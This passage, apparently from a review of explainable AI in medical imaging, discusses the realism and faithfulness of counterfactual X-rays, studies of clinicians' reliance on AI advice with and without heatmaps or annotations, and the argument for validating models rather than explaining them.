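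This result may not apply to other generators. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays*, which used images from a variational autoencoder. The 42 medical students and doctors in the study diagnosed real X-rays more accurately than generated ones. When asked which of two X-rays of the same patient was real, they scored 67.4 out of 100 on a sliding scale where guessing would score 50. In comparisons of pneumonia and effusion, the most confident participants tended to be the least accurate.

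How well people tell real images from fakes also depends on what they know. In *Using a Visual Turing Test*, Higaki, Kawada and colleagues (2022) asked nine cardiologists, none of whom had heard of GANs before the study, to tell real maps of blood flow in the heart from fake ones. They were right 61.1% of the time at first, and 80.0% of the time six months later, after learning that the fakes were slightly blurred. The GAN had not changed, so the first score partly reflected the cardiologists' unfamiliarity with GAN images.

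Experience in reading scans helps less. In a 2026 study of X-rays made by newer generators, only 7 of 17 radiologists noticed fakes among the images before anyone told them, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they were 70% accurate at telling real chest X-rays from those made by RoentGen, a diffusion model. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* reports that individual scores ranged from 62% to 78% and were unrelated to years of experience.

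### Why realism says nothing about faithfulness

A doctor can judge whether an image is realistic by comparing it with other scans, but can't judge whether it is faithful without knowing what the classifier uses. In the earlier example of the heart and the fluid, three classifiers that relied on different features gave the same probabilities for the same pair of images. A radiologist would rate the pair as equally realistic for all three, although at most one of the classifiers responds to both changes.

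The retinal study shows that realism and faithfulness can conflict. When Ilanchezian and colleagues steered the diffusion model with an ordinary classifier alone, the lesions it added to healthy retinas were hardly visible. To get convincing lesions, they also used a second, less accurate classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and limited how far its steering could depart from that of the first. The ophthalmologists saw these combined images, so the lesions they found realistic depended partly on the second classifier and on what the diffusion model had learned about retinas. Much smaller changes to the image might be enough to change the ordinary classifier's decision.

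Realism still matters because flaws such as a blurred rib or a missing wire can distract a reader from the relevant change. Developers can use realism ratings to find these flaws, but they need to run the classifier to test faithfulness.

### What clinicians ask for

In their comments, the residents' main complaint about saliency maps, made in 23 responses, was that the maps were correct but incomplete. The maps highlighted part of the heart but not its border, and left out the width of the chest, which a radiologist needs to judge whether the heart is too large. One resident wrote, "i understand where it examined but not how that means definite cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart).

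In 33 responses, residents said that the graded series improved their understanding, and some said they could see the heart's border move. Printing the cardiothoracic ratio beside each image would answer the complaint about saliency maps more directly. Singla and colleagues already calculate this ratio to evaluate their images, so it would be easy to add to the video. A resident could then see that the ratio had risen by only 0.03, and might wonder whether such a small change was enough to reverse the decision.

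Residents also wanted changes that were large enough to see and relevant to the diagnosis. These two requests are harder to meet because making a change easier to see can also exaggerate it.

Removing changes that clinicians consider irrelevant could make an explanation worse. One resident objected that "Decreasing the density does not impact how I assess for cardiomegaly". If a developer trained the generator to keep the density constant, residents would probably rate the new videos more highly. But if the classifier does respond to density, those videos would hide a shortcut it uses. The developer should first change the density of real X-rays without altering the heart, and check whether the classifier's predictions change. If they do, the resident has found a fault in the classifier, and the video should keep showing it. Otherwise, the density change can safely be removed.

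## Do visual explanations lead clinicians to better decisions?

A clinician can find an explanation helpful and still make worse diagnoses with it. To test for this, researchers need patients whose true diagnosis they know and some wrong predictions, because every real classifier makes them. An explanation that made every prediction more convincing would improve diagnoses when the classifier was right but worsen them when it was wrong.

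### How average accuracy can mislead

Suppose clinicians label 100 scans as healthy or diseased with help from a classifier that classifies 80 of them correctly. When they see only the prediction, they accept 90% of the correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation raises these rates to 97.5% and 60%.

| | Prediction alone | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, classifier right (80 scans) | 72 | 78 |
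| Correct diagnoses, classifier wrong (20 scans) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct diagnoses in total | 84 | 86 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 8 | 12 |

The explanation raises average accuracy by two points, but clinicians follow 12 wrong predictions instead of 8. If the classifier is right with probability $p$, the explanation changes accuracy by

$$0.075\,p - 0.20\,(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above about 0.73. At a hospital where the classifier is right 60% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy from 78% to 74.5%. A trial at the first hospital would therefore recommend an explanation that harms patients at the second.

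Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One simple measure is the share of right predictions that a clinician accepts minus the share of wrong predictions that they accept. A clinician who accepts every prediction scores 0. In the example, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.375, although average accuracy rises.

This score also rises with skill that has nothing to do with the classifier. A radiologist who ignored the predictions and was right about 90% of scans, both when the classifier was right and when it was wrong, would score 0.8. To separate reliance from skill, researchers can record a clinician's diagnosis before showing the prediction, then count how often the clinician changes it. *Calibrating Reliance* used this order with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI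 and spinal X-rays. Some professionals followed wrong advice, and others kept their first answer when the advice was right. However, the experiments tested AI advice in general rather than explanations.

Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) developed a measure of appropriate reliance on a system that estimates the stage of a pregnancy from images. The system explains its estimate with prototypes, typical examples that the new image resembles. These explanations made some clinicians worse at the task.

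Some studies leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, to keep the study short. Its researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance. A gain in such a study shows that people accepted good advice more often, but they might also have accepted bad advice more often if they had been given any.

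The choice of comparison also matters. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with a prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added. A reader who compared only the first and last figures would credit the map with a gain that came almost entirely from the prediction. The 0.8-point gain after the map was added amounts to about seven of the 875 readings and was not statistically significant. Because the map always came last, even that gain could have come from looking at the scan again.

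### Heatmaps and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested right and wrong advice on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Six of the predictions they saw came from AI models. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

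Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports the main results against a baseline accuracy of about 73%.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
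|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |

The heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the drop caused by the biased models. With the accurate models, the group that saw heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than the other group, but this is weak evidence of a benefit. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about one point between groups of this size, even if each clinician had made 18 independent judgements (three diagnoses for each of six patients). The comparison used fewer judgements per clinician because some of the six predictions came from biased models, so the typical chance gap would be larger.

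The harm from biased models was also much larger than the benefit from accurate ones. Without heatmaps, that benefit would disappear if about one in five predictions came from a model as biased as these.

The heatmaps showed that the biased models relied on areas outside the lungs, which should have made the bias easy to spot. Yet in one example, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density falls with age. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still fail to protect the patient. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Highlighted bones show which part of the image influenced the prediction, but the clinician still has to work out that the model was relying on the patient's age.

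This is also a problem for regulation, because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Clinicians in this study were able to review the model's logic but mostly failed to correct for the bias.

A counterfactual image might have made the bias easier to spot, by showing that the model stopped predicting pneumonia when the bones became denser. But clinicians might also have dismissed the denser bones as a flaw in the generated image. Nobody tested this, and we can't infer which would have happened from the result for heatmaps.

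### Annotated brain scans

Rejecting good advice also harms patients. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 people from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three sessions, once unaided, once with a plain prediction and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the study. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and the AI was right in 80% of cases.

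Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice, perhaps partly because correct advice was four times as common. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, rejecting 10% of the correct ones leads to four errors, the same number as following 40% of the wrong ones. If the AI had been right only half the time, following wrong advice might well have been the larger problem.

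The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, and they improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with correct, annotated advice compared with no AI. Someone who was right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time with this advice. The odds ratio therefore combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation, and it excludes the ten scans with wrong advice.

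Participants found annotated advice more useful than plain advice, especially the novices, who were trainees and doctors from other specialties. It didn't make them significantly faster. An earlier experiment with chest X-rays had similar results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that the researchers suggested doctors in internal and emergency medicine may benefit most from such software.

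An annotation on a bleed gives a reason for the prediction and shows the doctor where to look. A doctor who had overlooked a small bleed can then see and confirm it, whatever the classifier used to detect it. Most of the benefit may come from showing the doctor where to look, in which case the annotation would help even if it were unfaithful to the classifier.

An experiment published in *Radiology* suggested that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray (described in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 2024).

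In dermatology, explanations seem to have made clinicians perform worse, since they did best when they saw only the prediction. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on this research, which was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and tested similar images, heatmaps and text as explanations. A heatmap of a mole may be less useful than a mark on a bleed, because the doctor already knows where the mole is.

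In that research, people also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own opinion. Software could ask doctors to enter a first diagnosis before it shows them any AI output. This might protect them from wrong advice, but it could also make them more attached to their own mistakes, which was the bigger problem in the brain-scan study.

The format of a text-only explanation can also change how much physicians rely on AI. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without AI or with one of three kinds of text from a language model. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors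 are familiar with such lists, so a familiar format is not necessarily safe.

### Do the results apply to counterfactual images?

None of these experiments used counterfactual images made by a GAN, and their results for heatmaps and annotations may not apply to such images. Singla and colleagues asked residents for a diagnosis only before showing them an explanation. Mertes and colleagues mainly measured how well people without medical training predicted the classifier's decisions. Neither study shows whether GAN images help clinicians diagnose patients.

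Visual explanations could make clinicians' decisions better or worse. A counterfactual image lets a doctor compare the patient's scan with a version without the disease, which could make a faint sign easier to see. It could also make a wrong prediction more persuasive. If a classifier wrongly predicts pneumonia, the generator will produce an image of the same chest with clearer lungs, and the healthy original may look hazy next to it.

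The closest test is *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, the 2023 experiment with two radiologists and images from an autoencoder. Half of the 240 predictions were false positives, so the researchers could compare the effect on confidence in correct and incorrect predictions. On a five-point scale, the counterfactual images raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points more than heatmaps did (p = 0.01). For false positives, the difference was 0.04 points (p = 0.57).

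Confidence rose for correct predictions and hardly changed for incorrect ones, as one would want, but the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the two p-values suggest. The two effects differ by 0.11 points, and with this much variation between ratings, a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so counterfactual images may have raised confidence in right and wrong predictions about equally. The 0.15-point change is also small on a five-point scale, and the radiologists rated their confidence rather than making a diagnosis.

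### Learning from counterfactual X-rays

Counterfactual images might also improve decisions indirectly, by training doctors. A generator can show a student the same chest with and without a disease. Mohr and colleagues explored this with 26 medical students and 16 doctors, using images meant to illustrate diseases rather than explain a classifier.

In the part of the study meant for learning, participants saw a real X-ray of a healthy chest, pneumonia or effusion, with two generated images of the same patient showing the other two conditions. They marked which of the two showed a named condition on a sliding scale from 0 (the wrong image) to 100 (the right one). They averaged 67.0 over 18 rounds, and accuracy was 6.8% higher in the second half than in the first (p = 0.04).

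The participants may have learned to recognise the conditions, but they may also have got used to the task or to how this generator depicts disease. The study had no control group that practised with real X-rays. The researchers gave the ordinary diagnosis test only before the counterfactual exercise, so the study can't show whether participants became better at diagnosing real patients. Participants received no feedback on their answers, though Mohr and colleagues suggest adding it. With feedback, participants might learn more from the exercise, but they might also pick up more of the generator's mistakes.

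In another part of the study, participants chose follow-up steps, such as blood tests or medication, and could revise them after learning whether the X-ray was real or generated. They changed more of these choices when it was generated. The researchers counted the steps without judging whether they were right for the patient, so this result is weak evidence about the quality of the decisions.

### What doctors and patients prefer

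Patients may also see these explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares physicians with people standing in for patients, using clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes or mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones.

A counterfactual explanation can be a sentence rather than an image, such as "with a lower blood pressure, the model would have put you in the low-risk group", so this preference may not extend to redrawn scans. Preferring an explanation also doesn't show that it leads to better decisions. A patient may like to know what would have to be different, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what is causing the illness. A counterfactual image shows what would change the classifier's output, which may be neither a cause of the disease nor something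 treatment can alter.

### Should validation replace explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current explanation methods can't reassure a clinician about an individual decision. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung, but the clinician has to guess what in that area mattered to the model, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have used themselves. The explanation can also be wrong, and its errors are hard to detect for one patient. They recommended thoroughly testing the model's accuracy on many and varied patients instead, though they thought explanations could help developers find faults.

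Doctors already prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it works, although nobody fully understands how. The residents who assumed that a classifier measured the width of the heart, before they had seen any explanation, made the guess that Ghassemi and colleagues describe. Jabbour and colleagues' results also support the argument. The heatmaps didn't stop a biased model from misleading clinicians, but a test on younger and older patients could have exposed the bias before anyone used the model.

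Validation measures only a model's average accuracy, so if a model is right about 90% of patients, a doctor still wants to know whether this patient is among the other 10%. An explanation helps with this only if it looks different when the model is wrong. In the November 2026 test on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM maps were a poorer guide to whether the model was wrong than the classifier's own confidence. A radiologist might notice other clues, such as a map that highlights a text marker, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had similar clues and did not use them well enough.

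Validation can also miss a shortcut that is present in both the training and test data, as happened at first with the COVID-19 classifiers. Even when a test reveals a problem, it doesn't show the cause. These limits are good reasons for developers to use explanations, and Ghassemi and colleagues would largely agree, but they don't show that a clinician should rely on an explanation at the bedside.

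Supporters of counterfactual images could say that the argument applies mainly to heatmaps. A redrawn X-ray shows what changed as well as where, so the clinician has less to guess. But the classifier may ignore some of the changes, and a clinician can't run the restoration tests that would reveal this.

The brain-scan study is the strongest counterevidence, because its annotations led people to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. A well-validated model is of little use to a patient whose doctor overrules it, and validation figures alone may not persuade the doctor. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 Spanish health professionals rated their trust in AI in 16 invented scenarios. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on trust, compared with 0.10 for the model's stated accuracy and 0.71 for a familiar interface. These effects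 appear to be standardised.

The comparison depends on how far apart the accuracy figures in the scenarios were, and the participants rated their trust without making diagnoses. But if clinicians weigh explanations this heavily, an explanation could lead them to accept a model whether it is good or bad. Hospitals would then have to validate the explanation along with the model, by measuring how often their own clinicians follow the model's wrong predictions with and without the explanation.
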